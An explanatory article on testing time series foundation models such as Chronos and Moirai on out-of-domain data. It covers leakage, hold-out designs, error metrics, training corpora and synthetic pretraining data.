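# How Time Series Foundation Models Are Tested on Out-of-Domain Data

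## What zero-shot forecasting claims and what a test must keep out

A time series is a sequence of measurements at regular intervals, such as a city's hourly electricity load, a shop's daily sales, or a web page's weekly visits. A time series foundation model (TSFM) is a neural network that developers train once on many series from many sources, and that anyone can then use on a new series without further training. The initial training is called pretraining, and the real and synthetic series used for it make up the pretraining corpus. A zero-shot forecast uses only the new series' recent history as input and does not change the model's parameters.

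*TimeGPT-1* (Garza, Challu and Mergenthaler-Canseco, 2023) made an early version of the zero-shot claim, reporting that a single pretrained model gave accurate forecasts for datasets absent from its training. The practical appeal is that an organisation no longer has to build, tune and maintain a model for every series. *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* (Hyndman, 2026) counts this as a real change in how people produce forecasts, but not yet a demonstrated change in how accurate forecasts are in general. Accuracy is harder to establish because training corpora and tests mostly come from the same public archives. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) traced 401 datasets across 22 models and found that only 6% had stayed out of every model's training. A model may therefore score well because it has learned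 how series behave in general or because the test data was in its training corpus.

### From pretraining to a forecast

Chronos, a family of models from Amazon, is a convenient example because its mechanics are simple. To train it, Ansari, Stella and colleagues (*Chronos*, 2024) cut random windows from the series in their corpus, each with a context of 512 steps and the 64 steps that followed. They divided the values by the average absolute value of the context, which puts a city's power use and a shop's sales on a similar scale. They then rounded each value to one of about 4,000 bins. This turns a time series into a string of symbols from a fixed vocabulary, like text, so an ordinary language-model architecture can process it. For each next step, the network assigns a probability to every bin, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the bin containing the true value.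 Training made 200,000 such adjustments, each using 256 windows.

Forecasting uses the same setup with the parameters frozen. For hourly electricity load, the user supplies the latest 512 hours, about three weeks, as the context window. The model outputs probabilities for the next hour's value. The software draws one value from them, appends it to the history and repeats the process for each following hour. Undoing the scaling gives one possible future in megawatts. Ansari and colleagues drew 20 such futures per forecast, using their spread to express the uncertainty and their median as the point forecast. Chronos receives no dates or sampling frequency, so it must infer the daily and weekly cycles from three weeks of values and whatever its parameters retain from pretraining.

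Other model families follow the same plan with different components. TimesFM, from Google, groups consecutive values into patches and predicts what comes next from the patches so far. Moirai, from Salesforce, learns by filling in masked patches and accepts any number of related series at any sampling frequency. Lag-Llama represents each date by the values at chosen intervals before it. TimeGPT is a commercial model with closed weights. MOMENT targets several tasks besides forecasting, Tiny Time Mixers aims for zero-shot forecasting with a fraction of the usual number of parameters, and Time-MoE sends each input through a few of its many sub-networks. *TS-ICL* (2026) describes TiRex as a small recurrent network of 35 million parameters and Toto as a transformer for measurements from running software systems. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) explains that TabPFN-TS instead recasts a series as a regression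 on calendar and seasonal features and passes that to a general model for tables.

All of these models produce zero-shot forecasts. As *Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out, the label means only that nobody updates the parameters on the target series. A general language model that receives load figures as strings of digits meets that condition, and so does a system that looks up similar series in a database while it forecasts. Usage differs on whether the data must also be new. Ansari and colleagues reserve the term for forecasts on unseen datasets, while *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) treats the contents of the training corpus as a separate matter, so a forecast can be zero-shot in that sense even if the corpus contained the test data.

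### Why a cut-off date used to be enough

Classical methods such as ARIMA, exponential smoothing (ETS) and Theta fit a separate small model to each series. To test one on a city's electricity load, an analyst fits it to the values through December 2023 and scores its forecasts for 2024. Information about the test values could leak in only from the series' own future, and the cut-off date prevents that. Deep-learning forecasters such as DeepAR and PatchTST train on all the series in a dataset together, but the analyst still chooses the data and can cut every series off at the same date.

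A TSFM is pretrained on data that someone else chose, and its parameters reflect series from other places and dates. Meyer and colleagues conclude that correct time order within the test series no longer guarantees a fair test. The tester also has to know which series were in the pretraining corpus and when each one ended.

Say the test is one city's hourly load during 2024, and the city belongs to a public dataset of twenty cities in one country. Developers can keep the test data out of the corpus in three ways. (A domain here is the field a series comes from, such as energy or retail.)

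| Hold-out | Kept out of the corpus | Still allowed in | What a good score would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The twenty cities' load from 2024 on | Their load up to the end of 2023 | The model can continue series whose past it trained on |
| Dataset | Everything from the twenty cities | Load from other countries | The model can forecast a new collection of a familiar kind |
| Domain | Every energy series | Traffic, retail, weather, web visits | Patterns from other fields carry over to electricity load |

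A test is in-domain if it uses later parts of datasets whose earlier parts were in the training corpus. "Out-of-domain" is a looser term that covers any test on datasets outside the corpus, whether the developers removed one dataset or a whole field. For example, a corpus that excludes the load curves of twenty test cities may still contain thousands of other load curves.

These hold-outs still leave gaps. A dataset hold-out sets no date, so other countries' load for 2024 may remain in the training data. A temporal hold-out with a different cut-off for each dataset has the same problem. Meyer and colleagues want one global date, so that every test observation comes after the last training observation of every model in the comparison. Domains also overlap. Removing all energy data from the corpus still leaves road traffic, with its rush hours and quiet weekends, and Ansari and colleagues note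 that energy and transport series both tend to be highly seasonal. A model can then do well on load because load resembles traffic. This is still transfer between fields, but the fields are more alike than the word "domain" suggests.

Some popular datasets can no longer be used for a clean zero-shot test. For example, *Scale-Aware Pretraining of Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) omits the standard Electricity dataset from one of its zero-shot comparisons because most models' training corpora already contain it.

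### Leakage and familiarity

Direct leakage means that the training corpus contained the test observations, here the city's load for 2024. The model may then partly reproduce values from its training data while appearing to forecast them.

Whether training on the city's earlier load also counts as leakage depends on the definition. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, treat training on the earlier part of a test series as leakage because the series is no longer new to the model, even though the answers remain hidden. Chen and Wang do not regard training on the target's earlier history as test-data leakage in itself. A model pretrained on the city's past can still be tested on how well it forecasts the future, but not on how well it forecasts unfamiliar series.

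Indirect leakage is less obvious. It happens when the corpus lacks the city's 2024 load but contains closely related series over the same dates, such as the load of a town thirty kilometres away. If a heatwave in July 2024 pushed up demand in both places, the town's data carry information about the city's July load. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026) gives the example of a second sensor that recorded the same weather on the same days. This is a fault because a forecaster working in June 2024 could not have had the town's July load, so any advantage from it disappears in real use.

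Overlap is harder to judge when the corpus holds the city's load at fifteen-minute steps and the test uses hourly values. The fev-bench rules do not count versions resampled to another frequency as overlap. Meyer and colleagues would call them indirect leakage, and for load they seem to have the better argument, since the hourly value is the average of four quarter-hour readings. How far a model can exploit this is less certain, because 512 steps cover about three weeks of hourly data but only about five days of quarter-hourly data, so the same events have a rather different shape at each frequency.

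Domain familiarity is a separate issue. Suppose the training corpus contains ten years of electricity load data from other countries, all from before 2024, and none of it reveals what happened in the test year. A model trained on it has still learned that load dips at night, drops at weekends and climbs in cold weather, so it will probably forecast electricity load better than a model trained on retail sales.

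In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) argue that moving the test to later dates is not enough if the test is supposed to measure generalisation, because it removes memorised observations but not familiarity with the domain. They call for domain hold-outs, defined against what each developer discloses about its corpus. Chen and Wang, however, do not count pretraining on related series as leakage in itself, and Ansari and colleagues present learning from diverse domains as what improves accuracy on new data. Meyer and colleagues would let developers train on anything and make whoever builds the test responsible for ensuring that its data is new.

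Much of the disagreement can be resolved by asking whether the advantage would last. An advantage from leakage disappears when the model has to forecast the actual future, so a score that includes it is wrong for every user. An advantage from familiarity with electricity load lasts as long as load keeps following similar patterns, so a test on familiar domains gives a utility choosing a load forecaster a fair idea of the accuracy to expect. Someone with readings from a new kind of instrument, which no public archive covers, should expect worse accuracy than the same score suggests. Familiarity therefore leaves a result valid but limits which users it applies to. It also makes models harder to compare, because a win on electricity data may come from a better architecture or just from more electricity data in the corpus.

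### Measuring the error

Errors in megawatts and errors in web visits do not add up to anything, so benchmarks need a measure without units. The usual choice for point forecasts is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed. For one series it is

$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+H}\left|y_t-\hat{y}_t\right|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}\left|y_t-y_{t-m}\right|}$$

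where $y_t$ is the observed value, $\hat{y}_t$ the forecast, $T$ the length of the history, $H$ the number of steps to forecast and $m$ the number of steps in a season, 24 for hourly data with a daily cycle. The top line is the average size of the forecast's errors. The bottom line is the average error, over the history, of a seasonal naive forecast: a baseline that repeats the value from one season earlier, so that 6 p.m. tomorrow looks like 6 p.m. today. Lower is better.

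To work a small case by hand, we can divide the day into four blocks, so that $m=4$, and use two days of history in megawatts.

| | Night | Morning | Afternoon | Evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, history | 30 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Day 2, history | 32 | 54 | 63 | 43 |
| Day 3, actual | 36 | 60 | 66 | 46 |
| Day 3, forecast | 34 | 57 | 66 | 45 |

From day 1 to day 2 the load changed by 2, 4, 3 and 3, an average of 3. The forecast for day 3 missed by 2, 3, 0 and 1, an average of 1.5, so its MASE is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. A seasonal naive forecast for day 3 repeats day 2 and misses by 4, 6, 3 and 3, an average of 4, so its MASE is 4 / 3 = 1.33. The baseline scores above 1 because the denominator comes from the history, and the load changed more from day 2 to day 3 than from day 1 to day 2.

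MASE breaks down when the history is so flat that the denominator approaches zero. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found this with a Danish hydropower series that was zero except for one tiny reading. Two neural models forecast a small positive amount and got MASE scores of roughly 400 million and 60 million. This one series out of forty-seven raised the group's average by six orders of magnitude.

The older mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by the actual value, so a miss of 3 on a load of 60 counts as 5%. It fails far more often because the percentage is infinite or undefined when the actual value is zero, as it is for a solar farm's output at night. This was Hyndman and Koehler's main complaint about measures of this kind.

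A grid operator also needs to know how high the load might go, and for that a model gives quantiles. The 0.9 quantile is the level that the load should stay below nine times in ten. The quantile loss at level $q$ compares that forecast quantile, $\hat{y}$, with the observed value $y$. In the version that Shchur and colleagues use, it is

$$\text{QL}_q=\begin{cases}2q\,|y-\hat{y}| & \text{if the load comes in above the quantile}\\ 2(1-q)\,|y-\hat{y}| & \text{if it comes in below}\end{cases}$$

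If a model forecasts a 0.9 quantile of 70 megawatts and the load is 60, the loss is 2 × 0.1 × 10 = 2. If the load is 80, the loss is 2 × 0.9 × 10 = 18. An overconfident model that sets its upper quantiles too low therefore incurs a large loss whenever the load exceeds them, while one that sets them too high incurs a small loss every time. At $q=0.5$ the formula reduces to the absolute error.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends this to the whole forecast distribution by averaging the quantile loss over every level between 0 and 1. Benchmarks approximate it with a handful of levels, usually 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. The result is still in megawatts, so it needs scaling as well. Weighted quantile loss divides by the total of the observed values, and the scaled version in fev-bench divides by the denominator of MASE. Many papers report weighted quantile loss under the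 name CRPS. The point measure has changed too. Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT-Eval*, a widely used benchmark, paired CRPS with MAPE, whereas *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) lists MASE among the benchmark's metrics.

### From one series to a leaderboard

Some datasets are harder to forecast than others even after scaling, so leaderboards divide a model's score on each dataset by the seasonal naive score on the same dataset. In the worked example, this gives 0.5 / 1.33 = 0.375, so the model's error was 37.5% of the baseline's. A value of 1 would mean the model did no better than a forecast that repeats yesterday's values.

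The $n$ ratios are then combined using their geometric mean, which is the $n$-th root of their product. A model that halves the baseline's error on one dataset and doubles it on another gets √(0.5 × 2) = 1, which is sensible, whereas the ordinary average would give 1.25. Ansari and colleagues give another reason for using it, which is that the order of the models stays the same if another baseline replaces seasonal naive. fev-bench reports a skill score, one minus the geometric mean, so higher is better.

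Chen and Wang give a July 2026 snapshot of results on GIFT-Eval's 97 tasks. An automatic ARIMA had a relative quantile loss of 0.912, and N-BEATS, a neural network that needs training on each dataset, had 0.816. The pretrained models had much lower losses, with Moirai-2.0 at 0.516, TimesFM-2.5 at 0.490 and Chronos-2 at 0.485. All three were submitted with a declaration of no test-data leakage, but Chen and Wang caution that these declarations rest on documentation, not an independent audit of the pretraining corpora.

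Hyndman objects to such figures because one number across many fields can hide wide variation in performance on the kind of series a given user has. A model with a ratio of 0.4 on three electricity datasets and 1.1 on exchange rates has a geometric mean of 0.515, which looks excellent, but anyone forecasting exchange rates would do better to repeat the last value. The average also depends on the mix of datasets. Energy supplies 26 of the 96 datasets in fev-bench and nature only 5, so a corpus full of load curves improves the average much more than one full of river flows.

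## Moirai and Chronos: two mixed corpora and their first held-out tests

In 2024, teams at Salesforce and Amazon each assembled a large corpus of public time series, trained a model on it, and tested the model on datasets they had kept out of training. They used many of the same archives but divided them differently, so some datasets used to train one model were unseen test data for the other.

### What went into LOTSA

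Salesforce trained Moirai on the Large-scale Open Time Series Archive (LOTSA), which contains 27.6 billion observations from 105 datasets in nine domains. Earlier work had relied mainly on a few public collections, chiefly the Monash archive, a standard academic one, and the datasets that come with the GluonTS software library. In *Unified Training of Universal Time Series Forecasting Transformers*, Woo, Liu and colleagues (2024) put the combined size of those two sources at about 1 billion observations, which they considered too few for a general forecaster. Google had a larger private corpus for TimesFM, but most of it was search trends and Wikipedia page views.

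Energy supplies 59% of the observations in the mix, transport 18%, climate 15%, and economics and finance only 0.1%. Economics and finance has 23 datasets, as many as transport, but most of its series are monthly, quarterly or yearly and so contain few points. Hourly series supply about 72% of all observations, series recorded every few minutes another 25%, and quarterly and yearly series together about 0.01%.

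One dataset, Buildings-900K, makes up 57% of LOTSA and 96% of its energy data. It contains simulated hourly energy use for 900,000 buildings, so LOTSA's energy total greatly overstates how much real meter data it has.

The shares also depend on the counting method. Woo and colleagues count each time step once, even when a climate dataset holds dozens of variables at that step. Counting every variable separately would bring LOTSA to 231 billion values, 87% of them from two gridded climate datasets, ERA5 and CMIP6. Neither count matches the mix of data Moirai trained on, because its developers did not sample datasets in proportion to their size.

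### How the sampling rule changed the mix

Proportional sampling would have made more than half of Moirai's training examples simulated buildings. To avoid this, Woo and colleagues drew each example in stages. They picked a dataset, then a series within it (favouring longer series), then a random window from that series. The last 15% to 50% of the window became the part to predict. The probability of picking dataset $k$ was

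$$p_k=\frac{\omega_k}{\sum_i \omega_i},\qquad \omega_k=\min\left(\frac{n_k}{N},\;0.001\right)$$

where $n_k$ is the number of observations in the dataset and $N$ the number in the whole archive. The cap of 0.001 corresponds to 27.6 million observations. Any dataset larger than that counts as if it had exactly 27.6 million.

Buildings-900K, a dataset of simulated buildings, has 15.7 billion observations, so the cap cuts its weight from 0.568 to 0.001. M4 Monthly, a set of 48,000 monthly series from a forecasting competition, has 10.4 million observations and keeps its full weight of 0.00038. The capped weights of all 105 datasets add up to about 0.0276, so Buildings-900K gets 3.6% of the draws and M4 Monthly gets 1.4%. Buildings-900K is therefore drawn less than three times as often as M4 Monthly, compared with about 1,500 times as often without the cap.

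Repeating this for every dataset in LOTSA's published list gives the following approximate mix.

| Domain | Datasets | Share of observations | Approximate share of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 30 | 59.2% | 24% |
| Transport | 23 | 17.7% | 27% |
| Climate | 6 | 15.1% | 14% |
| Cloud computing | 3 | 5.5% | 11% |
| Web | 3 | 1.5% | 9% |
| Sales | 6 | 0.7% | 7% |
| Nature | 5 | 0.1% | 4% |
| Economics and finance | 23 | 0.1% | 3% |
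| Healthcare | 6 | 0.01% | 0.2% |

The real mix differed somewhat. Yang and colleagues count 170 subsets in LOTSA's listing, so some of the 105 datasets must consist of several parts, each of which would get its own cap. The overall pattern should still hold. The rule made the mix far more even, but only about one draw in thirty came from economics and finance and one in five hundred from healthcare, so Moirai was trained little on either field even though its corpus covered both.

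### Moirai on datasets it had trained on

Woo and colleagues first tested Moirai on 29 datasets from the Monash archive, in what they called an in-distribution test. LOTSA contains the earlier part of each dataset and the test used the final part, so this is a temporal hold-out with a separate cut-off for each dataset. The 13 baselines came from Monash's own benchmark and ranged from exponential smoothing to neural networks such as DeepAR and N-BEATS. They typically used a separate model for each dataset or series, while Moirai used one set of parameters for all 29 datasets.

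The score was the geometric mean, across datasets, of a model's mean absolute error divided by that of a naive forecast, which repeats the last value. All three sizes of Moirai beat every baseline. The smallest, with 14 million parameters, scored 0.655, which means its error was about a third lower than the naive forecast's.

The results varied a lot between datasets. On ride-hailing data, the largest Moirai had an error of 1.29, against 2.75 for the best baseline. On quarterly tourism, it only matched the naive forecast (15,820 against 15,845), while the classical Theta method had less than half that error (7,656). The average also depends heavily on one long sunspot record, on which the smallest model cut the naive error by 97%. Without that series, the smallest model's average would worsen from 0.655 to about 0.73, close to the better baselines, though the largest model would still lead.

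Woo and colleagues also trained the smallest Moirai on the Monash and GluonTS data alone, to test whether the larger LOTSA corpus helped. This version scored 0.809, worse than the 0.655 of the version trained on LOTSA. Both had trained on the earlier parts of the test datasets, so the additional data improved forecasts of series that were already partly in the training data. Woo and colleagues credit the diversity of the data, but LOTSA is also more than twenty times as large as the two collections, and the experiment does not separate the effect of diversity from that of size.

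### Moirai on datasets it had not trained on

For the out-of-distribution tests, Woo and colleagues kept whole datasets out of LOTSA. The first test used six of them and scored the forecast distributions with the weighted quantile loss. The main baselines were four neural networks (DeepAR, PatchTST, TiDE and TFT), each trained on the earlier part of the dataset it was tested on, with settings tuned for that dataset. The table gives the scores and, in the last column, some similar data that LOTSA does contain.

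| Held-out dataset | Moirai Base | Moirai Large | Best trained network | Seasonal naive | Similar data in LOTSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.055 | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.070 | Household and building load |
| Solar | 0.419 | 0.406 | 0.420 | 0.512 | Output of home solar panels |
| Walmart | 0.093 | 0.098 | 0.077 | 0.151 | Daily retail sales (M5) |
| Weather | 0.041 | 0.051 | 0.043 | 0.068 | Gridded global weather (ERA5) |
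| Istanbul Traffic | 0.116 | 0.112 | 0.108 | 0.257 | Road traffic in other cities |
| Turkey Power | 0.040 | 0.036 | 0.039 | 0.085 | Demand in Australian states |

At least one of these two Moirai models beat the best trained network on three datasets, and Moirai came close on two more. On Walmart, however, their errors were at least 21% higher than the best network's. Both models beat the seasonal naive forecast on every dataset, and the smallest Moirai beat it on all but Electricity, where it lost narrowly.

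The second test measured the accuracy of point forecasts 96 to 720 steps ahead. It reused Electricity and Weather and added four datasets of electrical transformer readings (ETT) from two Chinese stations, each sampled at two frequencies. Moirai Base had a lower mean squared error than all eight trained baselines on every dataset except Electricity. Moirai Large was less reliable. Its average error on one ETT dataset was 0.510, against 0.400 for the smallest Moirai, so a larger model did not consistently transfer better.

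None of these datasets came from a new domain. Seven of the ten are energy data, the largest field in LOTSA, and the other three come from transport, climate and sales, which LOTSA also covers. The tests are therefore dataset hold-outs, and they don't measure how well Moirai would forecast in a field it had never trained on. They are good evidence that a model trained on many electricity and traffic series can forecast another city's electricity or traffic without being fitted to that data, almost as well as a network trained for that task.

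Some of the held-out data more closely resembled data in the corpus. The held-out Walmart dataset records the retailer's sales, and so does M5, which is in the corpus and covers individual products. Woo and colleagues were stricter about road traffic. They left the popular Traffic dataset out of the zero-shot tests because it comes from the same California highway sensor system as 4.5 billion of LOTSA's observations.

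### How Amazon divided the Chronos datasets

Ansari and colleagues collected 55 datasets for Chronos and split them into three groups. They used 13 only for pretraining. They used another 15, called Benchmark I, for both pretraining and in-domain tests, holding out the last stretch of each series for testing. They kept the remaining 27, called Benchmark II, out of the pretraining corpus and used them for the zero-shot test. They wanted to keep as many commonly used datasets as possible for zero-shot testing while leaving enough variety to train on.

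The 28 training datasets contain about 890,000 series and 84 billion observations. Roughly 79 billion of those observations come from WeatherBench's hourly records of world weather, judging by the series lengths in the dataset list. As with LOTSA, the raw total is misleading, because the training procedure picked among the datasets with equal probability, so each supplied about one draw in 28 whatever its size. Nine of the datasets cover energy, seven nature (mostly weather), seven transport and one Wikipedia page views. The other four come from the M4 competition, which mixes economic, industrial, financial and demographic series. The weather data include the American rain gauge records that Yang and colleagues later used to measure how much a model gains from having seen the test data.

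Some datasets in Benchmark I are listed at several sampling frequencies, each with its own cut-off, so the training data can overlap with the test period. The weekly electricity test covers the last eight weeks, but the hourly version held out only the last 24 hours, so the corpus contained nearly all the hourly readings behind those weekly totals. The half-hourly taxi test has a similar problem, because an hourly version of the same rides was in the pretraining-only group, with no held-out period listed. Meyer and colleagues would call this indirect leakage.

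How much it helped is unclear. Chronos's largest model beat the best trained network by 12% on the taxi data and 14% on weekly electricity, but also by 18% on Melbourne pedestrian counts, which appear in the corpus at only one frequency.

Benchmark II avoids this problem, and its datasets differ more from the training corpus than Moirai's held-out sets did from theirs. Five of its datasets cover retail or healthcare, and no training dataset was specifically about either field. Five more cover banking, finance or economics, which the corpus included only through M4. Eight consist of quarterly or yearly series, frequencies that the corpus lacked. But four are energy datasets, one is road traffic and one is weather. Eleven are mixed collections from competitions, including the quarterly and yearly parts of M4. All of the benchmark's datasets were therefore held out from training, but only a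 small part of the benchmark tests held-out domains.

### Blending real series and inventing new ones

Public time series are scarce compared with text, so Ansari and colleagues added variety in two ways. The first, TSMixup, blends real series. It picks one, two or three series at random, cuts them to the same length (between 128 and 2,048 steps), and divides each by its average absolute value. It then adds them together using random weights that sum to one:

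$$\tilde{x}_t=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i\,\frac{x_t^{(i)}}{s_i},\qquad \lambda_i\geq 0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i=1$$

where $x_t^{(i)}$ is the value of series $i$ at step $t$, $s_i$ its average absolute value and $\lambda_i$ its weight.

Suppose the first series is a day of electricity load in four blocks, 30, 50, 60 and 40 megawatts, and the second is bicycle returns at one station, 2, 8, 4 and 6. Dividing each series by its average, 45 for the load and 5 for the bicycles, gives 0.67, 1.11, 1.33 and 0.89 for the load and 0.4, 1.6, 0.8 and 1.2 for the bicycles. With weights of 0.7 on the load and 0.3 on the bicycles, the blend is 0.59, 1.26, 1.17 and 0.98. This artificial series has a plausible pattern, with a morning peak like the bicycle series and a high afternoon like the load.

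Ansari and colleagues generated 10 million series this way. One in three used just a single original, so Chronos also trained on unblended data.

KernelSynth, the second method, uses no real data. It draws curves from a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole curves. A function called the kernel sets how closely the values at any two times are related, and so what kind of curve tends to come out. One of KernelSynth's basic kernels produces repeating patterns:

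$$\kappa(t,t')=\exp\left(-2\sin^2\left(\frac{\pi|t-t'|}{p}\right)\right)$$

With a period $p$ of 24, values 24 steps apart have a kernel value of 1 and are practically identical, while values 12 steps apart have a kernel value of 0.14 and are only loosely related. The curve therefore repeats every 24 steps, like hourly data with a daily cycle, but its shape within the cycle is random.

Other kernels give straight trends, smooth random variation or noise. KernelSynth chooses up to five kernels and adds or multiplies them. Adding a trend to a daily cycle gives a cycle that drifts upwards or downwards, and multiplying them gives one whose swings change in size. The team made a million such series, each 1,024 steps long, and used them for a tenth of the training examples.

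Artificial series cannot leak test observations, but their design reflects some knowledge of real data. The permitted periods include 7, 12, 24, 52 and 365, the cycles that calendars and working hours create.

Ansari and colleagues tested both additions on the 46-million-parameter version of Chronos. TSMixup made little difference on Benchmark I but improved the scores on Benchmark II. This is more direct evidence than Moirai's corpus experiment that variety helps with unseen datasets, because the blends add no new real observations and the improvement appeared on the held-out data. Adding KernelSynth series improved the scores on both benchmarks, most consistently when they made up about 10% of the training mix. Larger shares tended to make the forecasts worse, presumably because Gaussian processes do not reproduce every pattern in real series. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues,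 2026) still includes KernelSynth among several generators of artificial training data.

### The 2024 scores

The table shows the original results relative to the seasonal naive forecast, taken from the corrected version of the Chronos paper. An indexing error in the forecasting code had made the model's earlier published scores worse than they should have been.

| Model | Benchmark I, quantile loss | Benchmark I, MASE | Benchmark II, quantile loss | Benchmark II, MASE |
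|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos Large (710M parameters) | 0.564 | 0.695 | 0.645 | 0.823 |
| Chronos Mini (20M parameters) | 0.598 | 0.732 | 0.678 | 0.850 |
| PatchTST, trained on each dataset | 0.601 | 0.740 | 0.684 | 0.810 |
| TFT, trained on each dataset | 0.734 | 0.939 | 0.639 | 0.847 |
| AutoARIMA, fitted to each series | 0.876 | 0.941 | 0.761 | 0.908 |
| Moirai Large | 0.670 | 0.806 | 0.720 | 0.876 |

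Chronos Large led on Benchmark I. Although it had not been trained on the Benchmark II datasets, it came second there on both measures, just behind TFT on quantile loss and PatchTST on MASE.

Later models have beaten these scores. *Chronos-2* (2025), which introduces the newer model, reports a substantial improvement over Chronos-Bolt, an intermediate version, on the same 27 datasets. The 2024 table is now useful mainly for showing how the first models performed on data that differed to varying degrees from their training corpus.

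Chronos's score worsened from 0.564 to 0.645 on unseen data. The two benchmarks contain different datasets of different difficulty, so this gap does not isolate the effect of having trained on the data. PatchTST, which trained on every dataset in both benchmarks, worsened by about as much, from 0.601 to 0.684. On quantile loss, Chronos kept its lead over PatchTST but lost its large lead over TFT.

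Comparing fields within Benchmark II is more informative. On the five retail and healthcare datasets, Chronos Large beat the seasonal naive forecast every time, so training on other fields did help. But it also lost to TFT every time, with a quantile loss 13% higher on average. On the six datasets from energy, transport and nature, fields the corpus covered well, it beat TFT on all but Australian electricity demand, where its loss was nearly twice TFT's.

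One would expect this pattern if domain familiarity mattered, but eleven datasets are too few to settle whether it does. The amount of training data available to TFT also differed between datasets, with 100,000 series in one retail dataset and only eight in one energy dataset.

Chronos outperformed classical methods on the overall average but not on unfamiliar frequencies. AutoETS, an automatic version of exponential smoothing, beat Chronos Large on seven of the eight quarterly and yearly datasets.

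Many of these series are also very short, so the missing frequencies may not be the reason. The yearly series from the M1 competition average 24 points. Ansari and colleagues found that Chronos tends to underestimate a trend when it has too little history, and yearly series often contain little besides a trend.

The Chronos paper also reports training the 46-million-parameter model for another 1,000 steps on each test dataset. The model then took first place on Benchmark II, ahead of much larger zero-shot models, so the target data evidently contained useful information that it had not learned in pretraining.

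### What "zero-shot" meant in each paper

Both teams froze the model's parameters and kept the test datasets out of the training corpus. Chronos used the same settings for every dataset, while for Moirai, Woo and colleagues chose the history length and patch size separately for each dataset by trying several options on the period just before the test. This selection did not train the model or reveal the test values, but it used the target dataset for more than context. Someone with a short new series could not do the same.

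The Moirai and Chronos papers also differed in how they handled test data related to their training data. Woo and colleagues dropped Traffic from Moirai's test because their training corpus contained other data from the same source. The same rule would probably have excluded the quarterly and yearly M4 series from Chronos's zero-shot test, since its training corpus included the other four parts of M4.

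Neither team set a common cut-off date. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that a rigorous test would use only datasets that begin after the last observation in the corpus. They considered the risk of leakage minimal because the training and test datasets shared only broad categories. That is hard to accept for the Weather dataset in Benchmark II, which contains daily readings from Australian stations. The corpus included another set of such readings, as well as WeatherBench's global records from 1979 to 2018. Any benefit to Chronos seems to have been small, however, because Chronos Large scored 0.139 on Weather and PatchTST scored 0.143.

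Whether a dataset counted as held-out also depended on the model. Electricity was held out for Moirai but used to train Chronos. LOTSA contains at least part of 22 of the 27 datasets in Benchmark II, so most of Chronos's zero-shot test was not zero-shot for Moirai, as Ansari and colleagues warned. For seven of these datasets, LOTSA had no held-out period because some of the series were too short to split, so it included most of the test values. This direct leakage did not guarantee good forecasts, since AutoETS still beat Moirai Base on all seven. It could still have improved Moirai's forecasts, a possibility the GIFT-Eval team later examined by retraining the model without the overlapping data.

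Only five datasets in Benchmark II were new to both models: Dominick's supermarket data, American regional electricity load, exchange rates, and the transformer readings at two frequencies. Chronos Large had a lower quantile loss than Moirai Base and Moirai Large on the supermarket data and both sets of transformer readings. It tied with Moirai Base on electricity load and lost to both Moirai models on exchange rates. *Moirai 2.0* (2025), Salesforce's paper on its next model, restricts its main comparison to models with no test-data leakage.

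## Pretraining on synthetic, private or single-domain series

The surest way to keep public test data out of a pretraining corpus is to use no public data. Some developers have trained models on synthetic series, and one Amazon team used private sales records. Others kept the public data but changed its balance or amount. These deliberate changes to the corpus make it easier to see what transfer depends on than comparisons of finished models do.

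### Chronos-2 without real data

Chronos-2, the successor to Chronos, can forecast several related series together and use extra inputs such as a calendar of sales promotions. Its training corpus contains about 50 million blends of real series, 10 million synthetic single series, and 12 million synthetic groups of 2 to 32 related series. Ansari and colleagues drew single-series and multi-series tasks equally often, and every multi-series example was synthetic, so at least half of the standard model's training used synthetic data.

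The artificial groups start as single series from four generators. One is KernelSynth, another adds up random trends, seasonal cycles and noise, and the other two each simulate a classical forecasting model. A random function then links several of these series into a group. The links can be immediate, as when a retailer's total sales equal the sum of its shops' sales, or delayed, as when hospital admissions follow infections.

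The team retrained the model on parts of this mix. The table gives each version's skill score on quantile loss, as a percentage.

| Training data | fev-bench | Chronos Benchmark II | GIFT-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mix | 46.9 | 45.8 | 50.1 |
| Synthetic only | 44.9 | 45.3 | 49.1 |
| Real only | 41.9 | 43.1 | 48.4 |
| Full mix, but the model cannot share information between series | 43.6 | 44.1 | 49.0 |
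| No delayed links | 45.9 | 44.7 | 49.3 |
| No immediate links | 44.9 | 45.3 | 48.6 |

When pretrained without real data, the model scored between half a point and two points lower on skill. This version cannot have memorised a real series, so its 49.1% on GIFT-Eval comes entirely from transfer. In their first report on the model, Ansari and colleagues suggested that with more research, real data "may not even be required".

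The real-only version did worst on all three benchmarks, but removing the synthetic data also removed every multi-series example, so the comparison is not quite fair. A fairer comparison is with the version in the fourth row, which trained on the full mix but had to treat each series separately. It still beat the real-only version by 0.6 to 1.7 points, so the synthetic data seems to have helped with forecasting single series as well.

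The network behind the early version of TabPFN-TS was not trained on time series of any kind. That network, TabPFN, learned to predict one column of a table from the others, using artificial tables. To forecast, TabPFN-TS turns each time step into a row, and TabPFN predicts the future values using the past rows as examples. *From Tables to Time* (2025) reports that this approach was competitive with other pretrained models on GIFT-Eval, though not the best.

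A later version was also trained on artificial time series. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that this version had a skill score of 43.1% on fev-bench, second among the pretrained models to Chronos-2 (47.3%) and just ahead of TiRex (42.6%). However, TiRex won more of its head-to-head comparisons (83.4% against 73.6%). The TabPFN model also took about 300 times as long to run as Chronos-2.

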